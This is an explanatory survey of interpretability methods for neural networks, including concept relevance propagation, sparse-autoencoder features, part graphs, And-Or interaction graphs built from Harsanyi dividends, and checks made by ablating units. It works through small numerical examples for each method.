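A concept composition graph shows how a channel's relevance divides among the channels in the layers below. In one layer of VGG-16, channel 102 appeared to detect an "animal on branch", and it was relevant when the network recognised a bee-eater, a colourful bird, perched on a branch. Achtibat and colleagues passed that channel's relevance down one layer, added it up for each lower channel, and kept the two with the largest shares, then repeated the process for each of those two. The resulting channels included some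 related to the branch, such as "wood (horizontal)" and "brown, knobby", and some related to the plumage, such as "colorful feathers" and "colorful threads".

Each step down needs its own masked pass. A single pass from "animal on branch" gives the total relevance of a channel two layers below, but not how much of it passed through "wood (horizontal)". Setting a condition in the layers of both concepts isolates that part.

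A person can use the graph of a single prediction to correct a channel name chosen from examples. A channel called "animal in dry grassland" was relevant to a picture of a leopard. This channel drew mostly on vegetation channels, such as "trees, leaves and grass", but also on one called "dotted, spotted", so part of its contribution came from the animal's coat.

These graphs slightly resemble And-Or graphs, but their edges represent shares of relevance instead of logical relations. A graph that traces an "animal on branch" channel to feathers and wood therefore doesn't show whether the channel needs both or would respond to either one alone.

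### What CRP takes for granted

CRP inherits LRP's properties, including its dependence on the choice of rules. Under the positive-only rule, h₂ in the small network receives no relevance, so its heatmap would be blank and the explanation would not show x₁'s negative role. Masking cannot correct this because it only separates relevance that LRP has already distributed.

Achtibat and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that each channel stands for one concept. They reason that a filter applies the same weights at every position, so it detects the same pattern everywhere, but people may not recognise that pattern as one thing. They found an exception themselves in channel 350, which responds to both cars and coarse textures, and they acknowledge that several channels may encode a concept together. CRP can follow a group of channels as easily as one, but somebody has to decide which channels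 belong in the group.

Finally, a person has to be able to interpret the examples, which was difficult in some reported cases. When VGG-16 recognised a koala, four of the five most relevant channels in one layer pointed to its face, and it was unclear whether they responded to the fur, the eye or both. The fifth seemed to represent a tapered shape that had no obvious connection with the koala.

More varied examples sometimes solve this. The bird classifier's dataset contained only birds, so the examples for one of its channels were whole birds, often of the same species, with many features in common. When pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday objects and animals, were added, the common feature was dots about three pixels wide. One of the Northern Flicker's "dots" channels got its name this way.

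### New kinds of unit and model

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on CRP, pointed out in *From What to How* that methods such as CRP were typically limited to filters or neurons in convolutional networks. They wanted to explain CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The versions they studied process images with a transformer, in which single neurons often have no clear meaning.

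They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder with 30,000 features on the output of the last transformer block and treated each feature as a unit. Instead of using LRP, they scored each feature for a given prediction by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the match score. Switching features off in the resulting order lowered the match score faster than five other orderings, including a random one. A plain gradient may have worked well because only a normalisation step and a projection separate these features from the final comparison with the text. The gradient would probably be noisier for features further from the output.

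Dreyer and colleagues also automated the naming. For each feature, they used a second CLIP model to compare the images that most activated the feature with a long list of class names, and chose the closest name. This method always gives a name, even if none fits, so they looked for highly relevant features that matched their names poorly. These included features for "clipart" and "game rendering", which were not on the list.

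They also looked for features that mattered more to a prediction than was normal for its class, and found more than 220 failures. Some came from words with two meanings, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine.

A test on skin lesions gives good evidence that such scores can identify what a classifier uses. The researchers trained a simple classifier on a medical version of CLIP to recognise melanoma. Two of the most influential features for "not melanoma" responded to a red or pink tint in the image, with average relevances of 4.9% and 2.8%. When the researchers added red to the images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%, as expected if the classifier treated redness as evidence against melanoma. After they retrained it with random variation along the direction associated with redness, adding red reduced accuracy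 on melanomas by about 5 percentage points instead of about 21.

*SPARC* (2025) names a learned feature after the most common category among the 50 images that activate it most, if more than 30% of them belong to that category, so nearly 70% may show something else. It then starts its heatmaps from the combined activation of all the features with that name. Like CRP's maps that start from a channel, these heatmaps show where the model detected a concept, but not whether the concept affected the prediction.

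In language models, LRP can score learned features directly. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used it to find the sparse autoencoder features that Pythia-70M, a small language model, needs to match a verb to its subject. They kept the highest-scoring features, replaced everything else with its average activation, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. About 100 features, few enough for a person to read through, preserved most of it, whereas preserving half took roughly 1,500 neurons.

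However, the model also relied on the part of the activations that the autoencoder did not reconstruct. Removing this part from the main stream of information between layers severely damaged performance. Some of what the model uses therefore lies outside any feature a person could name.

Relevance seems to rank some kinds of units better than others. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares attribution methods by how well the top-ranked components preserve a language model's behaviour. For single neurons, AttnLRP scored higher on all eight grammar and arithmetic tasks than expected gradients, a method that averages gradients over many reference inputs. For whole attention heads and blocks of neurons, AttnLRP usually scored slightly lower.

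In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) applied the argument behind Relevance Maximization to language models. Earlier researchers had looked for language-specific neurons by measuring how often neurons activate. Le and Li instead chose neurons whose relevance had more extreme values in one language than in the others. They switched those neurons off in LLaMA2-7B and tested the model in English, Chinese and Vietnamese.

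Switching off the "Vietnamese" neurons lowered accuracy on a Vietnamese test from 37.2% to 22.3%. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 36.0%, and switching off neurons chosen by activation raised it slightly. Switching off the "Vietnamese" neurons also lowered accuracy by about 11 points in English and about 7 in Chinese, so many of them appear to be important in general.

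The method did not work for Chinese. The neurons that Le and Li chose lowered Chinese accuracy from 34.7% to 33.1%, a smaller drop than random neurons caused, and harmed English and Vietnamese more than Chinese.

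## The case for a graph that ties units to named object parts

CRP starts with the units that mattered to a prediction, and a person then names them. Between 2016 and 2018, Quanshi Zhang, Song-Chun Zhu and colleagues instead started with the name of a part, such as "head", and searched a trained network for units that could locate that part in a photograph.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Growing Interpretable Part Graphs on ConvNets via Multi-Shot Learning*, reasoned that a network trained to recognise animals must already respond to their body parts, even if nobody labelled those parts. A few labels should then be enough to pick out the right units and name them, without retraining the network. They also had practical uses in mind, such as teaching a robot to grasp a cup by its handle when there isn't time to label hundreds of handles first.

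Zhu had already used And-Or graphs in the image grammar he developed with Mumford, and both he and Zhang had since worked on learning such graphs from hand-designed image features such as edges. The new step was to learn them from a trained network's activations.

### The four layers

Here is what each layer holds in a graph for a bird's head, with the average number of children per node that Zhang and colleagues report for their graphs:

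| Layer | Type | In a graph for a bird's head | Average children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic part | OR | The head | 3 |
| Part template | AND | The head in one pose, such as a side view | 4,576 |
| Latent pattern | OR | A small region such as the eye, or nearby context such as the neck | 136 |
| Network unit | None | One position in one channel | None |

By these averages, a graph for one part has nearly 14,000 latent patterns, though diagrams of these graphs show only a few. People name the top two layers but not the latent patterns. Calling a latent pattern "eye" is an interpretation of the image regions it selects, so the same naming problem applies to most of the graph as to CRP's channels.

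### Following a bird's head through the graph

To find the head in a new photograph, the method runs the network and then works up the graph from the bottom, a process called parsing. A unit's score rises with its activation and falls with its distance from where its pattern usually appears. An inactive unit starts at −4.5. Each latent pattern has a square search area in one channel, about 75 pixels wide on the image, and takes the score of the best unit inside it.

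Each pattern also votes for where the centre of the head should be. It does this by adding a learned offset to the position of its best unit. The template's score is

S = max over c of Σ [Sᵢ − λ · min(‖vᵢ − c‖², d²)]

where Sᵢ is the score of pattern i, vᵢ is its vote, c is a possible centre and λ sets how much disagreement costs. The limit d is 37 pixels, and a vote further off than that costs no more, so one badly misplaced pattern cannot drag the centre across the image.

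Suppose a side-view template has only three patterns, with these invented values:

| Pattern | Score | Position | Offset to the centre | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 6 | (60, 40) | (+5, +5) | (65, 45) |
| Beak | 5 | (85, 50) | (−20, −5) | (65, 45) |
| Neck | 4 | (50, 80) | (+15, −29) | (65, 51) |

The best centre is (65, 47). The squared distances from it to the votes are 4, 4 and 16, so with λ = 0.1 the disagreement lowers the template's score by 2.4, from 15 to 12.6. A front-view template might score only 2 on the same photograph, because no active unit matches its pattern for the other eye. The OR node at the top selects the template with the higher score, so the parse is a side view with the head centred at (65, 47). The box drawn around it has the average size of the side-view heads that people labelled.

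Despite its name, the AND node therefore does not require every pattern to fit. A missing eye lowers the template's score, but the template can still score highest if enough other patterns fit. Since an OR node always picks its best child, a parse returns a location even when the head is hidden, and the only sign of this is a low score.

### Growing the graph from a few labels

A person first decides which poses need their own template, then draws a box around the part in one to four photographs of each pose. Three templates therefore require 3 to 12 labels. The method then automatically scores every possible latent pattern, meaning every combination of channel and position for the search square.

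Part of that score comes from the labelled photographs, where a pattern scores well if it is strongly active and correctly predicts the part's centre. The rest comes from all the photographs of the animal, labelled or not, where a pattern scores well if it is active in many of them, stays near its usual position and lies close to the part. This keeps the graph from fitting quirks of three particular birds. The highest-scoring patterns become the template's children. The network's weights don't change, so someone can later add a graph for the feet without changing the one for the head.

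### Choosing which label to ask for

Some labels are worth more than others. In Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Mining Object Parts from CNNs via Active Question-Answering*, the computer parses every unlabelled photograph, picks one and shows a person its guess. The person can give five answers:

- The guess is right.
- The template is right but the location is wrong.
- Both are wrong.
- The part has an appearance that the graph doesn't yet cover.
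- The part isn't in the picture.

The three middle answers lead to a request to draw a box, which either improves an existing template or starts a new one.

The method selects the photograph whose label is predicted to bring the largest gain over the whole collection. It assumes that labelling a photograph would raise its parsing score to the average of those already labelled, and would also raise the scores of similar photographs, with smaller increases for less similar ones. The gain is how much closer this would bring the confidence the graph assigns to each object having the part to the level suggested by earlier answers. A strangely posed bird may have a very low score, but labelling it would gain little because few other photographs resemble it.

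Most of the graphs' growth came from new poses. In graphs for six kinds of animal, the average number of templates rose from about 3 with 5 labels to about 16 with 30, while the number of patterns per template stayed at roughly 3,800. Zhang and colleagues note that the boundary between two templates was often so vague that an annotator could have chosen either.

### Separating the patterns mixed in one filter

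A filter may respond to a horse's head in one place and its neck in another. In *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018) set out to separate such patterns without part labels. Each node in their explanatory graph is one pattern from one filter, and each layer of the graph matches a convolutional layer of the network. Links join nodes in neighbouring layers that tend to be active together at a consistent distance apart.

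The method starts at the top layer and works down. It treats a channel's activations as a scatter of points, with more points where the activation is stronger, and fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to them. Each cluster is a pattern, and one extra component accounts for noise. In VGG-16, each filter gets 20 patterns in the two higher layers and 40 in the two lower ones.

What separates an ear from a neck is the layer above. Each pattern links to 15 patterns there, and each of these predicts where it should be:

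expected position = position of the upper pattern in this image + usual offset

If an ear usually lies 30 pixels above a face pattern, the method searches for it 30 pixels above the face in each photograph. It assigns an activation peak there to the ear, and a peak lower down to another pattern or to noise. Over 20 rounds, the method alternates between assigning activations to patterns and updating the patterns' offsets and links.

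Zhang and colleagues tested whether each node marks the same body part in different photographs of birds by measuring its distance from the labelled head, back and tail. If it does, these distances should hardly vary. They took the standard deviation of each distance, as a fraction of the image's diagonal, and averaged the three. For VGG-16, the average was 0.064 for the graph's nodes and 0.140 for whole filters. The other three networks they tested showed a smaller but still clear improvement. The measure is biased towards the graph, though, because the method builds nodes out of activations that keep steady distances from one another. As a more independent check, Zhang and colleagues also asked people to judge whether the image regions for each node showed the same part, and the nodes again did better than raw filters.

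### What the methods assume

Both kinds of graph rely on parts keeping fairly stable positions relative to each other. Separate templates and search squares allow for some movement, but a bird with its head tucked under its wing would need its own template. The methods also rely on useful patterns recurring across photographs, so a detector that matters only for a rare pose may look like noise.

In the tests, the researchers cropped every photograph to the animal using the dataset's bounding boxes, because they considered finding the animal a separate and largely solved problem. Cropping also fixes the animal's size and rough position, which makes its parts easier to find.

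Zhang and colleagues took VGG-16, already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further to tell one kind of animal from background, a narrower task than a typical classifier performs. A graph for a bird's head therefore describes a network that separates birds from background, rather than one that separates a Northern Flicker from other woodpeckers.

### How well the graphs find parts

The tests covered 37 animal categories: six from Pascal VOC, 30 from ImageNet, and the CUB collection of 11,800 bird photographs, treated as a single category. The researchers compared the original part graph with nine other methods, including Fast R-CNN (a standard object detector at the time), older models that represent an object as movable parts, a method that picks whole channels to represent a part, and simple classifiers trained on VGG-16's later features.

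With three labels, the graph's error in locating a bird's head (the forehead, in this dataset) was 0.11 of the bird's diagonal, compared with 0.23 for the best competitor. For a bird measuring 300 pixels from corner to corner, that is about 33 pixels instead of 70. With 12 labels, the graph's error fell to 0.08, compared with 0.22 for the best competitor.

The results for animal heads in Pascal VOC depend more on the measure:

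| Measure | Labels | Part graph | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted centre lies inside the true box | 3 | 73.0% | 35.3% |
| Predicted centre lies inside the true box | 12 | 75.1% | 54.5% |
| Predicted box sufficiently overlaps the true box | 3 | 29.2% | 15.5% |
| Predicted box sufficiently overlaps the true box | 12 | 34.6% | 31.3% |

Adding nine labels hardly changed how often the graph found the centre, which fits the claim that the network already contained the detectors and the labels only selected them. The competing methods gained much more from the extra labels and nearly matched the graph on box overlap, partly because the graph gives every head in a given pose the same size of box.

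Active question-answering made better use of labels. For birds' heads, it had an error of 0.063 with 10 labels from 28 questions, compared with 0.108 for a part graph built from 20 randomly chosen labels and 0.199 for Fast R-CNN with 60 labels. The advantage was smaller on the 30 ImageNet animals, where the graph's error with 10 labels (0.113) was slightly higher than Fast R-CNN's with 30 (0.105). With 30 labels, the graph's error fell to 0.091.

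In *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) built And-Or graphs from the explanatory graph's nodes, using three head labels per animal to attach the name "head". This worked at least as well as using the labels to search for patterns directly. The errors were 0.086 compared with 0.092 for CUB birds, 0.125 compared with 0.134 for ImageNet animals, and practically equal for Pascal VOC. The patterns therefore had not depended on the labels. Zhang and colleagues still call the explanatory graph a rough representation of what the network has learned, and say it remains hard to separate textures from a filter's other patterns.

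The tests give good evidence that the network's units carry information about where parts are. A method could hardly learn from a few boxes to find heads across 200 species of bird unless the activations already held most of the information it needed. It is harder to tell how much of the accuracy comes from the cropping, because none of the competing methods simply guessed the same spot every time. Such a guess might do quite well for a torso, which usually fills the middle of a cropped photograph.

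### Whether the classifier used the part

The tests don't show that the network used the head to classify the picture as a bird, because neither kind of graph uses the class score. Some units in the part graph may not respond to the head, because that graph also accepts patterns on the neck.

Zhang and colleagues compared heatmaps of the explanatory graph's strongest patterns with heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to show which regions affect a class score. The graph's heatmaps covered the animal's whole body fairly evenly, while Grad-CAM's concentrated on the most distinctive parts. They present the even coverage as an advantage, and it helps someone who wants to list what the network can detect. As an explanation of a prediction, however, it includes parts that may have contributed very little. They also mention earlier work in which a network used features of the hair to decide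 whether a person was smiling. A graph of that network might locate the mouth correctly and still give the wrong idea of how the network reached its answer.

LRP could partly fill this gap, because it assigns relevance scores to the units that a parse selects. Summing these scores would estimate how much the located head contributed, subject to the usual doubts about LRP's rules.

### Later graphs of concepts

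Zhang's later And-Or graphs represent interactions between inputs and leave out units. Other researchers kept the idea of a graph of visual parts but tried to connect it to the prediction.

*A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks* (Ge, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) introduced structural concept graphs, which need no part labels. For each class, the method cuts up training images, groups similar pieces and keeps the groups to which the class score is most sensitive, as measured with Kim and colleagues' concept activation vectors. When the method was given only 50 ambulance images, most of these pieces came from the background, so the researchers added an initial step that uses Grad-CAM to restrict the search to regions that matter for the class. For "fire engine", the top four concepts were the grille, the bumper, a wheel and the ladder.

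Each concept found in a new image becomes a node, and links between each pair of nodes record their positions and how much one depends on the other. A second network takes these graphs as input, one for each candidate class, and learns to give the same output as the original classifier. During training, the researchers masked concepts at random so that the second network would also learn to match the classifier when a concept was missing. They used gradients in the second network to score how much each concept and each link counted for or against a class.

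This lets an explanation cover the alternative classes too. When GoogLeNet correctly labelled a picture "school bus", all four school-bus concepts and their arrangement counted in favour. Nearly all the concepts for "fire engine" and "ambulance" counted against those classes. A part graph doesn't show what counts for or against a class. However, the scores describe the second network, which receives only a few concepts per class and could reach the same answers in a different way from the original.

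*ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) examines how simple concepts give rise to complex ones in a network's filters. It starts with a fixed list of concepts arranged in levels. For handwritten digits, these run from strokes such as "vertical", through shapes such as "cornered", to the digits themselves. For each filter, the method makes an image of the pattern the filter has learned and blends it into the input. An attention layer, trained as part of the network, then scores how strongly the blended image relates to each concept.

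To link concepts across layers, the method compares these scores over many images. If the score for "cornered shape" at one filter and the score for "digit 7" at a filter in the next layer rise and fall together, it draws a pathway between them. These pathways represent correlations, whereas the links in CRP's composition graphs represent shares of relevance. A seven always has a corner, so the two scores could move together even if the later filter did not use the earlier one's output. The method also ignores the sign of the correlation, so it can draw a pathway between two concepts when one score falls as the other rises.

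Mu and colleagues call their pathways faithful, meaning that both concepts are among the strongest at their filters. This is much weaker than showing that the earlier concept helped produce the later one. A small intervention on the digits is more informative. When they brightened the corner of a digit, the scores for both "cornered shape" and "digit 7" rose. This supports a connection between the two concepts, though the intervention changes the image rather than a particular filter.

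The networks were small, with three convolutional layers for telling odd digits from even ones and five for telling carnivores from herbivores among ten kinds of animal. For the second task, the researchers adapted a list of 49 concepts from an existing set of animal attributes. Zhang and colleagues needed only a few boxes for each object part, but anyone applying ConceptFlow to a new subject must first supply a whole hierarchy of concepts.

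## The case for treating combinations of inputs as concepts

A part graph shows where a network locates a bird's head, but it doesn't explain the network's score. Quanshi Zhang's group later tried to explain the score itself, without using the network's units. They define a concept as a set of inputs, such as "take", "it" and "easy", that together add something to the output that no smaller subset adds. In another example, from *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the words "green" and "hand" in "He is a green hand" together push a language model towards the meaning "beginner".

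An advantage of this definition, as Ren and colleagues point out, is that each concept has a clear boundary, because it consists of an exact list of inputs. Someone has to study example images to decide that channel 274 means "fur", whereas the inputs that make up "take it easy" are already listed.

### Calculating an effect

To measure the effect of a combination, researchers run the network on masked versions of the input. Let v(x_T) be the output when only the inputs in the set T keep their real values and all the others have their baseline values. For two inputs, the joint effect is the output with both present, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. The general formula for a set S is

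w_S = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(x_T), summed over every subset T of S

where |S| is the number of inputs in S. A masked output counts positively if T leaves out an even number of S's members, and negatively if it leaves out an odd number. The result is whatever part of v(x_S) the smaller subsets don't explain. The economist John Harsanyi introduced this quantity in 1963 in a study of bargaining among several people, and it is known as the Harsanyi dividend.

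Ren and colleagues used simple formulas to illustrate it, such as

3x₁ − 2x₂x₃ − x₃x₄x₅ + 5x₄x₆

where every input is either 1 or 0. If all six inputs are 1 and the baseline value is 0, the dividends are just the coefficients: 3 for x₁ alone, −2 for x₂ and x₃ together, and so on, with 0 for every combination that has no term of its own. For a neural network, the method does the reverse. It starts from the outputs and finds the formula of this kind that reproduces them for one input and all its masked versions.

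The small network used earlier to explain LRP has inputs of 2 and 1 and an output of 5. With zero as the baseline value, it gives:

| Inputs kept | h₁ | h₂ | Output (2h₁ − h₂) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 − 0 − 4 + 0 = 1 |

The joint effect of 1 comes from the ReLU function in h₂. When only x₂ is present, ReLU replaces the sum of −1 in h₂ with 0, so x₂ has no effect through that unit. When x₁ is also present, x₂ lowers h₂ from 4 to 3. Because h₂ is subtracted from the output, the output rises by 1.

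### From combinations to single inputs

LRP gives each input one number, so to compare the two methods, we have to divide the joint effect between x₁ and x₂. The Shapley value does this by adding the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the output changes when each input is added. In this network, x₁ adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. x₂ adds 4 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its value is 4.5.

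Harsanyi proved that splitting every joint effect equally among its members gives the same answer:

φ_i = Σ w_S / |S|, summed over every set S that contains input i

Here x₁ gets half of the joint effect, and x₂ gets the other half plus its own 4.

LRP's basic rule gave the inputs relevances of 0 and 5. These add up to the output, as the Shapley values do. The two methods give different numbers because the basic rule uses only the network's state on this input, where both hidden units are active and the output is 5x₂. The Shapley value also accounts for the fact that h₂ would switch off if x₁ were missing. The list of effects is more informative than either pair of numbers because it shows that x₁ contributes only in combination with x₂.

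### Concepts without units

The calculation works for any model that produces a number, because it uses only inputs and outputs. Ren and colleagues also applied it to XGBoost and LightGBM, which are built from decision trees and have no neurons.

In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) contrast this approach with research on single neurons or circuits. They argue that the whole network encodes each interaction, and that interactions may be more fundamental than neurons because the same ones appear in different models. They also acknowledge that a network may encode other kinds of pattern, and that their method only projects these onto AND and OR interactions.

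In a very small network, we can trace an interaction to a particular hidden unit. Applying the formula to each hidden unit of the example gives a joint effect of 0 for h₁ and −1 for h₂, so the whole interaction arises in h₂. A deep network has many more places where inputs can combine, and applying the formula to its output doesn't show which of them matter. Anyone who wants to edit or switch off the responsible unit therefore needs another method to find it.

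### Building the graph

Ren and colleagues turn the effects into an And-Or graph in several steps, and a sentence they discuss shows what each step does. They gave "it's just not very smart" to a network that judges whether film reviews are positive. Counting "'s" and the full stop, the sentence has seven inputs and therefore 128 masked versions, including the original. The network processes every version, and the formula turns the outputs into effects. These are the effects of "not", "very" and "smart" on the score for a positive review:

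| Words | Effect |
|---|---|
| not, smart | −13.48 |
| not, very | −12.83 |
| smart | 6.57 |
| very, smart | 3.72 |
| not | 0.94 |
| not, very, smart | 0.84 |
| very | −0.20 |

"Smart" raises the score, and "very smart" raises it further. "Not" has little effect alone, but its joint effect with "smart" lowers the score by more than 13. With every other word masked, "very smart" scores 10.09 above the fully masked sentence and "not very smart" scores 14.44 below it. The network handles the negation correctly, and the effects show which pairs of words are responsible. A heatmap with one colour per word would not show that "smart" counts as praise until "not" is added.

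The graph has the words at the bottom, an AND node for each interaction above them, and a root at the top that adds up the effects of all its active children. Ren and colleagues call the root an OR node, but an OR node in a part graph selects a single child.

### Adjusting the baseline values

The effects depend on what the network receives in place of a masked input. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue that this replacement, called the baseline value, should remove every effect that involves the input without creating new ones. Suppose a network recognises a bird's head from the forehead, eyes and beak together. If masking only blurs the forehead, part of the joint effect remains, and the calculation wrongly attributes it to the eyes and beak. If masking turns all three parts black, the network may respond to the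 black shape, which would be a new effect.

Attributions can depend heavily on the baseline values that replace masked inputs. For example, the function (p − 2)(q − 3) outputs 1 when p = 3 and q = 4. The natural baseline values are 2 for p and 3 for q, because either one makes the product zero. With these baselines, the only effect is a joint effect of 1, and each input has a Shapley value of 0.5. If both baseline values are 1 instead, the output with both inputs masked is 2, the separate effects are −4 for p and −3 for q, and the joint effect is 6. The Shapley values then become −1 for p and 0 for q.

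For most networks, nobody knows the right baseline values. Ren and colleagues start with each input's average over the dataset, or with black for images of handwritten digits. They then adjust the values within a small range to minimize the total strength of the weak interactions. They reason that a bad baseline value breaks one real interaction into several spurious ones, so the right value should give the simplest graph.

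That is plausible, but the simplest graph isn't always the most accurate. In the small network, raising the baseline value of x₁ from 0 to 0.5 makes the joint effect disappear. The effects become 0 for x₁ and 5 for x₂, and the Shapley values match LRP's relevances exactly. This happens because the sum in h₂ is exactly 0 when x₁ is 0.5 and x₂ is 1, so ReLU has no negative number to replace. But if "absent" means an input of 0 for this network, the new baseline has removed a real interaction.

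### Dropping and merging interactions

Even a seven-word sentence has 127 possible interactions, which is too many to read. Ren and colleagues keep only the strongest and measure how much they explain with the ratio

R = Σ|w_S| / (Σ|w_S| + |Δ|)

The sums include only the interactions that are kept, and Δ is the part of the change in output that those interactions leave unexplained. For "not very smart" with the other words masked, the four strongest interactions add up to −16.02 and all seven add up to −14.44, so Δ is 1.58 and R is 96%. R can overstate how much the kept interactions explain, because positive and negative effects among the dropped interactions cancel out in Δ.

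The last step shortens the graph by merging groups of inputs that appear in several interactions. In the full sentence, the network had these four interactions, among others:

- just, not, very, smart
- just, not, smart, full stop
- it, just, not, very
- 's, just, not, very, smart

Drawing the four interactions separately takes 17 links from words to AND nodes. All four contain "just" and "not", so adding a node for that pair reduces the number of links to 15, including the two that connect the pair to its words. The reduction grows with the number of interactions that share a group of words.

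Ren and colleagues choose which groups become nodes using the minimum description length principle, which means looking for the description that takes the least space overall. A new node makes the list of nodes longer but can make each interaction shorter to write down. Nodes that appear in strong interactions get short codes, as common letters do in Morse code. Each round, the method adds the group that saves the most space per input in the group. It stops when no group would shorten the description, or when the best remaining group belongs to only one interaction.

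Merging "just" and "not" preserves their order, because the network has already processed the sentence as written. When Ren and colleagues changed the sentence to "it's not just very smart", the combined effect of "just", "not", "very" and "smart" went from −0.72 to 3.56, so the same four words can form a different concept in a different order.

Some repeated effects are less informative. The interactions within "not very smart" had exactly the same effects in "he is just not very smart", but this was guaranteed. Calculating these effects involves masking all the other words, and the three words are in the same positions in both sentences, so the network receives the same masked inputs.

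### What a graph shows about an error

Ren and colleagues also drew graphs for reviews that the network misclassified, colouring interactions red if they favoured the correct answer and blue if they favoured the wrong one. They traced the mistake in one review to the strong influence of "originality" and "cleverness", and in another to that of "painfully" and "bad". They concluded that the feeling expressed by a few words can outweigh the meaning of the whole sentence.

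A word of praise also raised the score in "not very smart", but its interaction with "not" more than reversed the effect. In the misjudged reviews, the interactions that favored the right answer were too weak to do this. A developer could use such a graph to decide what to test next, such as the effect of adding or removing a negation. The graph covers only the original sentence and its masked versions, so it doesn't establish on its own how the network would respond to the edited sentence.

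### When either word is enough

In "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective is enough to make the review negative. Suppose the score is 0 with neither adjective and −2 with one or both. The Harsanyi dividends are then −2 for "boring", −2 for "disappointing" and +2 for the pair. The +2 only corrects for counting the same criticism twice, and does not mean that the two adjectives together express praise.

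Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, handle such cases with OR interactions. An OR interaction contributes its effect if at least one of its inputs is present, and disappears only when all of them are masked. The film review then needs a single OR interaction of −2. The formula resembles the earlier one, but it removes the inputs in T from the full set N instead of keeping only those:

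w_S(OR) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(x_{N∖T}), summed over every subset T of S

It applies to any set with at least one input. The output with everything masked is added separately.

Either formula alone can reproduce all the outputs. The small network has AND effects of 0, 4 and 1 for x₁, x₂ and the pair, but OR effects of 1, 5 and −1 fit its outputs equally well. With x₂ alone, the OR effects give 5 − 1 = 4, which matches the network's output. The outputs therefore don't determine whether two inputs have an AND or an OR relation, and researchers need another reason to choose.

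Li and Zhang choose the mixture with the smallest total effect, ignoring signs. They divide the output for each masked version into two parts:

v_AND = ½v + p

v_OR = ½v − p

The AND formula explains one part and the OR formula explains the other. Each masked version has its own p, and the method adjusts all the p values together to minimize the sum of the absolute effects. This tends to push many effects to zero and leave a few strong ones. For the small network, the total is 5 with the AND description and 7 with the OR description. No mixture gets below 5, so the method keeps the AND description. For the film review, it keeps the single OR interaction, which has a total of 2, compared with 6 for the AND description.

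The fit also allows small errors, because matching every output exactly can require many tiny interactions. Li and Zhang suggest a limit of 5% of the difference between the output for the full input and the output with everything masked. More recently, Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 2% of that difference, averaged over inputs.

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which uses the same division into halves, gives another reason to allow for errors: a little noise in the outputs can greatly distort interactions among many inputs. The formula for ten inputs adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs. If each output were off by only 0.01, the calculated effect could be off by as much as about 10.

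Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this kind of fit in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* to explain which token a language model would produce next. They measured the output in log-odds, so each effect multiplies the token's odds. In one prompt, an AND interaction between "strong" and "spatial" raised the log-odds of "variation" by 0.87, making its odds about 2.4 times as high. In another, an OR interaction between "fly" and "airspace" lowered the log-odds of "rules" by 0.53, reducing its odds by about 41%. They typically found 50 to 150 interactions per prompt, so even a sparse explanation can be long.

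### Why studies use about ten inputs

The number of masked versions doubles with every input:

| Inputs | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 13 | 8,192 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 25 | 33,554,432 |

Explaining a 100-word prompt would take about 10³⁰ runs, whereas LRP would still take only two passes. The difference hardly matters for small models. On a five-layer network trained on census data, each explanation took Ren and colleagues 0.018 seconds, about the same as LRP. For large language models, it is a serious limitation, and Lou and colleagues give it as the reason they didn't test larger models.

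Researchers keep the number of combinations down by grouping inputs or selecting some of them. Ren and colleagues divided handwritten digits into eight parts by hand, and did the same with photographs of faces to explain how a network recognised eyeglasses. Explaining one face then took about four seconds. Ren and colleagues also suggest ignoring interactions between distant parts of an image. Lou and colleagues randomly chose ten meaningful words from each prompt.

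For most of their image tests, Zhang and colleagues divided an early layer's activations into a grid of 25 blocks and used the ten with the strongest average activation. One analysis had to cover the whole grid, but they considered 25 inputs computationally intractable, so they paired neighbouring blocks to reduce the number to 13.

Choosing ten blocks affects the explanation as well as the amount of computation, because the other 15 stay visible in every masked version. Ren and colleagues proved that when an input is never masked, the calculation adds each of its interactions to the effect of the other inputs in that interaction. If x₂ is always present in the small network, x₁ gets the full joint effect of 1 and appears to act alone. Similarly, if researchers selected "take" and "it" but left "easy" permanently visible, the graph would credit the meaning of the whole phrase to "take it".

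## The case for checking attributions by changing the model's internals

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a network computes its answers, often change the network's internal units instead of masking inputs. To test a claim that a channel raised a score, they switch the channel off, run the network again and see whether the score falls. On this view, an attribution is an estimate of the effect of such an intervention, and researchers should judge it by running the intervention.

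### Switching off parts of the small network

In the small network from the earlier sections, the inputs are 2 and 1, the hidden units h₁ and h₂ are 4 and 3, and the output, 2h₁ − h₂, is 5. Setting each component to zero in turn gives:

| Set to zero | New output | Fall in the output | Relevance (basic rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | −3 | 8 | 8 |
| h₂ | 8 | −3 | −3 |
| x₁ | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 5 | 5 |

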